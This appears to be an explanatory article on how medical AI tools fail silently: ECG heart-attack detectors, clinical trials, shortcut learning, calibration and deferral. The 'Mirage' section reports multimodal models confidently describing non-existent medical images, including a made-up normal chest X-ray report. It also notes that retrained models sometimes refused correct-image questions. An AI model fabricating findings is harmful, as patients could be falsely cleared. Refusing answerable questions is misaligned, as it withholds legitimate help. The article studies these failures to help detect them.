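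Of the 224 missed patients, 167 had scores of 0.05 or lower, far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would have caught blocked arteries in the other 57 but raised false alarms from 237 to 818. In Bui and colleagues' terms, the man's result was a loud failure if somebody saw the score, and most of the others were silent failures.

The tool also caught cases that the existing methods silently missed. A 68-year-old woman with a blocked artery met neither the standard nor the extended criteria. The older software labeled her ECG "early repolarization", which is usually harmless, but Queen of Hearts gave her a score of 0.93.

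The Korean tool AiTiA MI has a more cautious design. It looks for any heart attack, including those without a blocked artery, and sorts patients into three groups. It clears those with an estimated probability below 2%, flags those at 41.8% or above, and leaves everyone else for further tests. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two groups of European emergency patients. The paper calls the study prospective because the researchers followed a set plan to enrol the patients and establish their diagnoses, but they ran the tool afterwards, and the treating doctors never saw its output.

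AiTiA MI cleared 57 patients who were having heart attacks, including four with blocked arteries. It detected about 97.5% of heart attacks, short of its developers' target of 99%, and no lower threshold reached that target. Of the 57 patients, 32 had a type 2 infarction, in which the heart gets less oxygen than it needs, usually without a clot. Type 2 infarctions made up about 20% of the heart attacks in the European groups but only 5% in the Korean data used to develop the tool. Women accounted for 36% of the patients and 56% of the missed heart attacks, although Champetier and colleagues warn against reading much into such small numbers.

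| | *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* | Lindow and colleagues | Champetier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or episodes | 2,263 | 24,511 | 12,596 |
| Disease sought | Blocked artery | Blocked artery | Any heart attack |
| Number with the disease | 489 (21.6%) | 467 (1.9%) | About 2,350 (19%) |
| Number with the disease whom the tool cleared | 95 (19%) | 224 (48%) | 57 (2.4%) |
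| Everyone whom the tool cleared | 1,758 | 24,031 | 2,143 |
| Share of clear results that were wrong | 5.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The tool in the Swedish study missed nearly half of the blocked arteries, but the study still has the lowest share of wrong clear results because few of its patients had a blocked artery, as in the cancer screening example. A clear result lowered a patient's chance of having a blocked artery from about 1 in 52 to 1 in 107.

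For this reason, a high negative predictive value is weak support for using a tool to rule out heart attacks. In *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction*, Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies and took the negative predictive value of 98.7% as support for early rule-out. But the pooled sensitivity for heart attacks without ST elevation was only 65%. Choi and colleagues cite a study of high-risk patients without ST elevation in which the negative predictive value was 57%, so 43% of the negative results were wrong.

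Troponin was a better test than the ECG tool in the European study. After the tool had cleared 2,143 patients, a low first troponin result cleared about 2,100 more. Overall sensitivity hardly changed, so almost all the missed heart attacks came from the ECG step. The ECG's main advantage is speed, which matters most for finding a blocked artery at once. Speed is a much weaker reason to send someone home before the blood test is back.

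A tool can also do harm by contradicting a doctor who is right. Cooper and colleagues studied 304 patients at a Houston hospital whom doctors had sent for emergency angiography. Of these, 186 had a blocked artery and 118 were false alarms. Queen of Hearts correctly identified 86 of the false alarms but also cleared 20 patients with blocked arteries. If the hospital had let the tool cancel procedures, it would have spared the 86 a needless emergency angiography but delayed treatment for the 20. Cooper and colleagues concluded that Queen of Hearts should not be a stand-alone test.

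### Do patients do better?

All these studies measure how well a tool reads ECGs that someone had already acted on. None of them shows that using the tool helps patients. In the international evaluation, the model would have given a positive result for blocked arteries an average of three hours earlier than the ST-elevation criteria. But the study did not test whether patients would have received treatment sooner, as Marchetta, Granata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*.

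Results from old data may also overstate how well a tool detects disease. In the meta-analysis by Gaelzer and colleagues, pooled sensitivity was 92.3% in retrospective studies and 66.2% in prospective ones. Only a few of the studies were prospective, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, tested a tool in live use at a hospital in Busan, South Korea. Doctors saw its output on alternate days. On those days, the average time from arrival to reopening the artery was 40 minutes, compared with 47 on the other days. About 17% of patients died in hospital in both groups. A panel of doctors who saw only the ECGs decided which patients had ST elevation, so a blocked artery that did not show on the ECG would not have counted as a miss.

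The main randomised trial is ARISE, which Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues ran at a Taipei hospital in 2022 and 2023. The researchers assigned more than 43,000 patients to AI or standard care by date, according to MDedge. When the tool detected an ST-elevation infarction, it alerted the cardiologist on duty. Among emergency patients with this kind of infarction, the median time from arrival to reopening the artery was 82 minutes with AI and 96 minutes with standard care.

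In the AI group, 85 patients died of heart disease, compared with 116 in the standard group. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* suggests that more consistent treatment times contributed to this. They are unlikely to explain much of the 31-death difference, because only 68 patients in the standard group had a confirmed ST-elevation infarction with a blocked artery, and most such patients survive even without faster treatment. Deaths from any cause were slightly more common in the AI group, at 1,153 compared with 1,127. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023), a summary of the first results, reports no significant difference in heart function or length of stay.

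The tool in ARISE also missed patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports a sensitivity of 87%, so the tool failed to flag about 10 of the 77 patients with this kind of infarction in the AI group. The true number may be higher, because patients who never had angiography could have had undetected blockages.

The evidence of benefit is better for a different kind of tool, AI-ECG alerts. The same review describes a randomised trial that tested these alerts in 15,965 hospital patients, with death from any cause as the main outcome. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, although the confidence interval includes a reduction close to zero.

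In both trials, the tool added warnings to ordinary care. Patients it failed to flag still had blood tests and an ECG that a doctor could read, so a miss did little harm unless the lack of an alert reassured someone. The results therefore support using AI to find extra cases, but they do not show how much harm a tool would do if hospitals stopped testing patients it did not flag.

### Weak hearts and missed rhythms

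Some heart disease develops more slowly, so a miss can stay hidden for months, as with cancer. A weak heart may cause no symptoms at first, and a patient whose disease the tool missed loses time in which drugs could have helped. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* describes a tool for detecting a very low ejection fraction in outpatients. Its sensitivity was 92.6% at the site where its developers built it and 63.6% elsewhere. Its negative predictive value fell only from 100.0% to 99.8%, so a hospital watching only that figure would not have noticed that the tool was missing more than a third of cases.

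Abnormal heart rhythms are hard to catch because they come and go. Medtronic's LINQ monitors sit under the skin to detect rhythms such as atrial fibrillation, which can lead to a stroke, and pauses in the heartbeat. Such devices often send false alerts, and Medtronic describes its AI software, AccuRhythm, as a way to filter them out. If the software filters out a true alert, the clinic receives nothing, just as it would if the patient's heartbeat were normal.

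Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found at least 16 reports to the FDA claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 cases, that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the other cases to data display problems and some to "user confusion", but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each. The company states in its product literature that the software can misclassify real abnormal rhythms.

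Neither 16 nor one is a good estimate of how often the monitors miss something, because reports to the FDA are often incomplete and cannot establish the cause, and someone has to notice a missing alert before reporting it. Medtronic's distinction between the AI and the display matters more for finding the fault than for protecting the patient. If the device detects an abnormal rhythm but the clinic's screen does not show it, the patient still goes without treatment.

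## Why can a model be wrong and confident at once?

In Sweden, Queen of Hearts gave a score close to zero to most of the blocked arteries it missed, which looks like near-certainty that there was no blockage. But a network's confidence measures only how strongly its calculations favour one answer over another, and it can be very high even when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

### How a network calculates its confidence

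The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the logits are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the confidence in class *i* is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …]

where exp(*z*) means 2.718… raised to the power *z*. Suppose a mammogram produces a logit of 1 for "cancer" and 4 for "no cancer". Then exp(1) is 2.72, exp(4) is 54.60, and their sum is 57.32. The confidence in "no cancer" is 54.60 / 57.32, or 95.3%, and the confidence in "cancer" is 4.7%.

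With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. Softmax then reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), the sigmoid function, which *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) gives alongside the general formula. A gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 95.3%, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%. Logits of −9 and −6 would therefore produce 95.3%, although logits that low might mean the image fits neither class.

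The two confidences must add up to 100%, so the network cannot output "neither". Given a photograph of a cat, it would still divide 100% between "cancer" and "no cancer". Nothing in the calculation compares the image with the training data, which the network does not store. Standard training does not fix this, because it adjusts the network's outputs only on the training images.

A model's confidence can even rise as its input becomes less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common type. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits, which are the scores the network converts into confidence, change linearly with the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers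 eventually moves it into a region that extends forever. From there, the gap between the logits keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%.

The proof does not directly apply to images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. Also, not all networks behave this way. Hein and colleagues also showed that an older design, which measures how far each input lies from the training examples, splits its confidence almost evenly between the classes when the input is far from all the examples.

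### Corrupted images, new scanners and unseen variants

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a tool receives in use. Bungert and colleagues distinguish three forms in medical images: corrupted images, images from new sites or scanners, and variants of a disease absent from the training data. They created each form by, for example, blurring or brightening images, or leaving one hospital's images or one type of lesion out of the training data.

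To measure silent failures, they ranked the predictions by confidence, removed the least confident ones step by step, and averaged the error rates of those that remained at each step. The table gives this average as a percentage (lower is better), with the classifier's own softmax output as the confidence score.

| | No shift | Corrupted images | New site or scanner | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
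| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | Not tested | 12.1 |

Image corruption did moderate damage on average, but it can change the model's answer for an individual patient. In one example, brightening a photograph made a malignant skin lesion look smoother and paler, like a benign one.

A diagnostic model can perform poorly on images from new equipment even when the images look normal to a doctor. Challen and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing eye disease that worked well on scans from one machine but not on those from another, until its developers added a step to standardise the scans.

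The worst result came from two variants of skin lesions that Bungert and colleagues had kept out of the training data: benign lesions resembling keratoses, and actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage that the study counted as malignant. Some of the benign ones had the rough skin and irregular shapes that marked malignant lesions in the training data, so the classifier got them wrong with high confidence. The error rate was about 49%, which means that discarding the uncertain predictions hardly helped.

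A variant can also be in the training data but too rare for the model to learn well, as type 2 heart attacks were in the Korean data used to train AiTiA MI.

### Change over time

A tool that suits a hospital's patients at first can stop suiting them later. Challen and colleagues cite Davis and colleagues' study of models that predict acute kidney injury. As the condition became less common, the models produced more and more false alarms because they still reflected the older, higher rate. If a disease became more common instead, a model trained on the old rate would tend to underestimate the risk and miss more cases.

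Equipment changes too. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* discusses scanners that make images from the sound that tissue gives off when light hits it. Sensors wear out, and engineers update the software and replace parts, so the same scanner produces slightly different images from year to year. If researchers scan the sick volunteers first and the healthy ones later, a network can learn to tell earlier images from later ones and appear to diagnose the disease.

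### Hidden stratification

Even without any shift, a tool that performs well on average can work badly for some group of patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look and behave differently, and if nobody labels the subtypes, nobody can calculate the tool's sensitivity for each one.

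Suppose a developer tests a tool on 1,000 patients with cancer, 40 of whom have a rare, aggressive subtype.

| | Patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subtypes | 960 | 930 | 30 | 96.9% |
| Aggressive subtype | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| All cancers | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The developer can truthfully report a sensitivity of 95% even though the tool misses half of the aggressive cancers. These make up 4% of the cases but 40% of the misses. If the tool missed every one of them, overall sensitivity would fall only to 93%. A smaller test would be even less informative, because a sample of 100 cancers would include about four of the aggressive subtype, and missing two of four could easily be bad luck.

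Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder version of this in a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The network caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of the misses. Doctors would also most want help with subtle fractures, since they rarely need software to find obvious ones.

Developers now often check results separately by age, sex and other recorded details, but this finds only failures in groups that somebody thought to record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that performance can also drop because of properties of the image signal that are not in the clinical records.

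### Shortcut learning

Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not it has to do with the disease. A shortcut is a feature that happens to accompany the disease in the training data, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A neural network could identify which of these two sources an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy.

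The study measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new images from both hospitals, but ranking patients only by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861. When the network was tested within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. At Indiana, the third hospital system, it was 0.815, though this figure is imprecise because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there.

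To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When they made it about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. If a patient has pneumonia at the hospital where it is rare, using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis widens the gap between the logits in the wrong direction and makes the network more confident that the patient is healthy.

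During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data collected this way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. The networks relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Pasting a marker typical of the positive images into an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

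Testing at another hospital, the usual remedy, does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, were also present in the outside data and made the networks look better than they were.

A shortcut is especially dangerous when it is a sign of treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let out trapped air. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network for detecting collapsed lungs and found an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases in the test data had a drain, the overall AUC was still 0.87. The network therefore performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives might depend on the result.

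Newer models have reduced this problem without removing it. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on both X-rays and written medical knowledge. The AUC was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, a much smaller difference. The model was still overconfident, slightly more so for patients without a drain. The comparison is rough because software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five "no drain" images the researchers checked by eye showed a drain.

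*RoentMod* (2025) reports another shortcut in recent chest X-ray models, which used signs of one disease as evidence for a different one. The researchers removed it by adding artificially altered X-rays to the training data. ECG tools can also learn shortcuts. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* tested whether each ECG machine's brand, software version and location could predict heart attacks on their own. If they can, a network could learn to rely on them too.

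### Wrong labels

Training pushes a network's confidence in the labelled answer towards 100%, even when the label is wrong. If enough patients with a disease are labelled "healthy", the network learns to classify similar patients as healthy with high confidence. A test that uses labels from the same source will count these misses as correct answers.

Large datasets contain many labelling errors, because software often extracts the labels from radiologists' reports. Pedersen and colleagues found a plain grey image in one public collection of chest X-rays and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in another. Errors this crude are probably rare, and disagreement between experts is a more common problem. Challen and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, which has no sharp definition, so different doctors label the same kind of X-ray differently.

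Radiologists also leave out findings that seem unimportant. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that in a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 60% of the images showing worn joints had the label "abnormal". A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for worn joints, compared with 0.91 overall. The researchers doubt that missing worn joints in this way would harm anyone, since the condition is seldom urgent.

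### Higher miss rates in under-served groups

People who get less medical care appear less often in medical datasets. Liu and Yu (2026) warn in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* that a model can miss more cases of serious disease when a subgroup is scarce in its training data. Labels can make this worse. If doctors have tended to overlook a disease in some group, the records describe many sick people in that group as healthy, and a model trained on those records will repeat the mistake.

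*Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists underdiagnosis of particular subgroups among the hidden failures of medical imaging systems. The best-known evidence comes from a 2021 study by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, in which chest X-ray classifiers wrongly reported "no finding" more often for patients from under-served groups, and more often still for those in two such groups, such as Hispanic women. Women were also over-represented among the patients whose heart attacks AiTiA MI missed in Europe, although the numbers were small.

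A diagnostic model sometimes performs better for the patients it was expected to serve worse. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o judge whether skin lesions were malignant. At first it did about equally well on light and dark skin. When the researchers added a few solved examples to the prompt, it improved for patients with darker skin and got worse for those with lighter skin. They found a similar pattern in an open model. A hospital could therefore create a gap between groups just by changing the prompt.

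### Findings from images that do not exist

Software can also produce a confident result when part of its input is missing. Challen and colleagues give the example of a "low risk" result based on incomplete data. In 2026, researchers showed that multimodal models, which take both text and images, can do this even when they receive no image.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models of the time with 200 newly written questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, but didn't include any images. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing any doubt. When the researchers added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described non-existent images 90 to 100% of the time.

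Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. They distinguish it from a hallucination, in which a model reports false details in an image it was given.

Researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The model reported diseases more often than normal results, and urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. GPT-5 answered one question about a missing chest X-ray with a complete report, in the format radiologists use, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. An invented disease would at least lead to further tests, but an invented normal result could give a patient the all-clear when a scan has failed to upload.

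These results came from the interfaces that programmers use to build models into other software. Asadi and colleagues saw fewer mirages in the ordinary chat versions, until they added the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt. Hospital software that connects to a model through a programming interface would not have the chat version's protections. Asadi told Live Science that safeguards will not completely prevent the effect, as Zieba reports in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*.

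Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the problem. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard tests of image understanding, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It outscored both the leading models and the average radiologist because the wording of the questions gave away many of the answers.

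In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), researchers asked a model which structure a large dark mass on a scan was growing from. It answered "pituitary gland" whether they supplied the relevant scan, an unrelated image or a blank one.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to how developers train these models. They prove that, for a question *Q*, an image *V* and a correct answer *A*, the best model that ignores the image has a training error only *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) higher than the best model that uses it. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When a model can mostly predict the answer from the question, the difference in error is close to zero. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model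 for answering without the right one.

Ahmed and colleagues retrained ten models to answer questions when given the right image and to decline when given a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated image. In tests without the right image, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the retrained models sometimes refused to answer even when the image was correct. One model did so in 3.5–25% of cases, depending on the training run.

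The retrained models no longer described blank images. Most of the remaining mirages occurred when a model received the wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. In a hospital, people would also find that mix-up hard to notice, because the report would describe a real chest and could fit the question.

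## Can a model flag its own mistakes?

A confidence score can be too high on every case and still be useful, as long as it is lower for wrong results than for right ones. A hospital could then accept the results with the highest scores and have a doctor read the other cases. This arrangement, called deferral, is the main technical defence against silent failures. It works only as well as the score separates errors from correct results.

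### Deferral on ten cases

Someone must choose the cut-off score for deferral in advance, usually by looking at past cases with known diagnoses. Suppose a tool classifies ten skin lesions and gets two wrong. The table lists all ten, from the most confident classification to the least.

| Case | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
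| 2 | 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | Wrong | 30% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.95 | Right | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.91 | Right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.86 | Right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.80 | Right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.74 | Right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.63 | Wrong | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Right | 100% | 20.0% |

Coverage is the share of cases the tool itself answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Each row gives both figures for a cut-off that accepts that row's case and all cases above it.

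With a cut-off of 0.70, the tool answers eight cases and defers two, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 1 in 8. Deferral catches the error in case 9 and sends case 10 to a doctor needlessly. Case 3 is a silent failure, and catching it would require a cut-off above 0.97. The doctor would then have to examine eight of the ten lesions, six of which the tool had classified correctly.

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all the possible cut-offs:

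AURC = (1/*n*) × Σ (errors among the *k* most confident cases / *k*), for *k* = 1 to *n*

For the ten lesions, the AURC is the average of the last column, 16.4%. It would be 3.1% if the two errors had the lowest confidence scores and 48.6% if they had the highest. A random order would give 20% on average, which is the tool's overall error rate, so this confidence score is only slightly better than random.

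The AURC gives a lot of weight to confident errors. Case 3 accounts for 14.3 of its 16.4 percentage points and case 9 for 2.1. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this is too much weight. They propose dividing the silent failures at each cut-off by all the cases, including the deferred ones. The average for the ten lesions is then 10%, with 8 points from case 3 and 2 from case 9. When they compared 13 confidence methods on six datasets, the new measure substantially changed the ranking on five of the datasets, so a small difference in AURC is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

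Tied confidence scores also cause problems, because networks often give many cases a confidence of exactly 1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that one existing program for computing the AURC ordered tied cases arbitrarily, which added noise to the results.

Researchers also use the AUC, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen correct result has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten lesions form 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong result, and the correct result has the higher confidence in 9 of them, so the AUC is 0.56. Unlike the AURC, the AUC does not depend on how many errors the classifier makes.

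### Ways to calculate confidence

The simplest score is the highest softmax value, the probability that the network assigns to the class it predicts. It requires no extra computing.

Other methods test how stable the prediction is. During training, developers often switch off random parts of a network, a technique called dropout, so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this when the tool is in use. The software runs the same image perhaps ten times, with different parts switched off each time, and averages the outputs or measures how much they vary. An ensemble does something similar with several networks, each trained from a different random starting point. Training an ensemble takes several times as much computation as training one network, and if all the networks have learned the same shortcut, they will all give the same wrong answer.

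Developers can also train a separate network to estimate confidence. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that one such network, ConfidNet, takes the features the classifier extracted from the image and predicts the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Suppose a classifier is 95.3% confident in "no cancer" for a scan that does show cancer. ConfidNet is trained to output 4.7% for this scan, because that is the probability the classifier gave to "cancer".

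Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the training data, usually by measuring how far its features lie from those of the training images. *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection* describes a system that uses it to remove unknown heart rhythms before a classifier sorts the rest. This helps guard against inputs the model was never meant to receive, but many silent failures occur on inputs that look ordinary. A malignant lesion that resembles benign ones may lie close to benign training examples and so pass the check. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse than plain softmax at detecting errors.

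### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. Developers run the model on calibration cases with known diagnoses and find a limit that would keep the true diagnosis in the set for, say, 90% of them. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis within that limit. If it contains both "cancer" and "no cancer", a human takes the case. Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues used the method in *Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12‐Lead ECGs* to sort patients into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, with thresholds meant to keep the error rate below 10%.

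The attraction is a mathematical guarantee. If the new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases, then

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *α* is the error rate that the developers have chosen. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor its own confidence scores are, but it is an average over all patients. A tool that cleared everybody in the earlier screening example would meet a 99% guarantee while missing every cancer.

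This weakness also appears with real data. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that standard conformal prediction reached its overall target on hospital records but fell short for several clinically important groups. The guarantee can also fail altogether when a tool moves to a new hospital. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that it broke down when the images changed and when only the mix of diagnoses changed.

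Developers can set a separate limit for patients who have the disease, one of the three variants that Dzikowicz and colleagues tried, or they can recalibrate the tool at each hospital. Both remedies require many confirmed cases, and a hospital may have few if the disease is rare.

### What the benchmarks found

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The test was fairly easy, because they did not deliberately alter the images or leave out any variant of a disease. No method consistently beat the highest softmax value. The scores detected errors with AUCs above 0.75 on every dataset, but a cut-off that flagged 20% of the correct predictions still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. Ensembles made the predictions more accurate but did not consistently make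 the remaining errors easier to find.

A year later, Bungert and colleagues tested nine methods under distribution shift, on skin lesions, chest X-rays, lung nodules and microscope images of cells, and found none of them reliable. The more elaborate methods did little better than plain softmax. On types of skin lesion that were missing from the training data, all nine had an AURC between 45.5% and 51.1%, with softmax at 49.3%. In one published example, ConfidNet gave the maximum confidence of 1.0 to a malignant lesion that the classifier had labelled benign, so no cut-off could have caught the error.

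Averaging the softmax values over several dropout runs gave the best results overall, though the gain was small (22.1% instead of 23.1% on X-rays from new sites). The methods' ranking changed from one shift to another. The method that did best on the unseen skin lesions did worst on unseen variants of lung nodules, with an AURC of 20.2% compared with 12.1% for plain softmax. It also outperformed the others on skin images from one cancer centre but did poorly on those from another. A hospital rarely knows in advance which shift it will face, so it would have trouble choosing a method even if one suited its case.

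### Why calibration does not find the errors

A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still fail to flag any errors, as in the screening example, where all the clear results had the same confidence. If a tool gives 1,000 results, each with a calibrated confidence of 99%, about ten will be wrong, and any cut-off will either accept all 1,000 or defer them all.

The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, would be zero for this tool. It sorts the results into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence, giving larger groups more weight:

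ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*n*) × |accuracy*ₘ* − confidence*ₘ*|

Bernhardt and colleagues used a simulation to show that calibration has little to do with detecting errors. Two models made the same 10,000 predictions. One was perfectly calibrated, while the other squeezed every confidence score into the range from 90% to 100%, so that 20% became 92%. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, respectively, but both had an AUC of 0.82 for detecting errors because the squeezing did not change the cases' ranking by confidence.

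Temperature scaling, a common way of correcting overconfidence, has the same limitation. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between two logits, so if the gap is 6 in one case and 3 in another, the gaps become 3 and 1.5, and the confidences fall from 99.8% and 95.3% to 95.3% and 81.8%. The model is still more confident in the first case than in the second. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) makes the same point, that temperature scaling improves calibration but doesn't change the ranking. Calibration is still useful because a doctor weighing the risk of a biopsy against the risk of cancer needs a realistic probability.

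A model's average calibration can look good even when deferral is doing harm. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Deferring uncertain cases made the remaining predictions worse, when it should have made them better. The best standard model, which combined health records with chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.739 without deferral and 0.705 averaged over different amounts of deferral. It was often uncertain when it was right and confident when it was wrong, especially about the less common conditions.

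Temperature scaling slightly improved this model's average calibration but left the 0.705 unchanged. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised that figure to 0.764 but more than doubled the average calibration error. These averages are only a rough guide because the results varied a lot between conditions. Still, a buyer who judged the models by calibration error would have picked the wrong one.

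### Deferral in studies from 2025 and 2026

The most encouraging result comes from breast screening. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied deferral to 41,469 past mammograms from the Dutch screening programme, using half to choose the cut-offs and half to test them. The software's result was final when its certainty was high, which was the case for 38% of the mammograms, and two radiologists read the rest. The programme would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7 with double reading alone, and recalled about as many women.

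The software was better at detecting cancer when its result was "certain" (AUC 0.96) than when it was not (0.87). With a "certain" result, it would have missed only one cancer that radiologists had found, an in-situ cancer in a 52-year-old woman whose mammogram one of the two radiologists had also judged normal. But the software's sensitivity in the "certain" cases was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading, so about one in seven cancers in that group would still have had a confident all-clear. Most of these were presumably interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed too. The cut-offs also came from the same screening unit as the test cases, so it is unclear how they would work elsewhere.

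A threshold set at one hospital can perform much worse at another. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but only about 0.8% at Stanford. It still scored patients with the condition higher than patients without it 83% of the time, so most of the drop came from a threshold that did not suit the new hospital. Choosing a new threshold using a sample of local patients could have reversed much of the drop.

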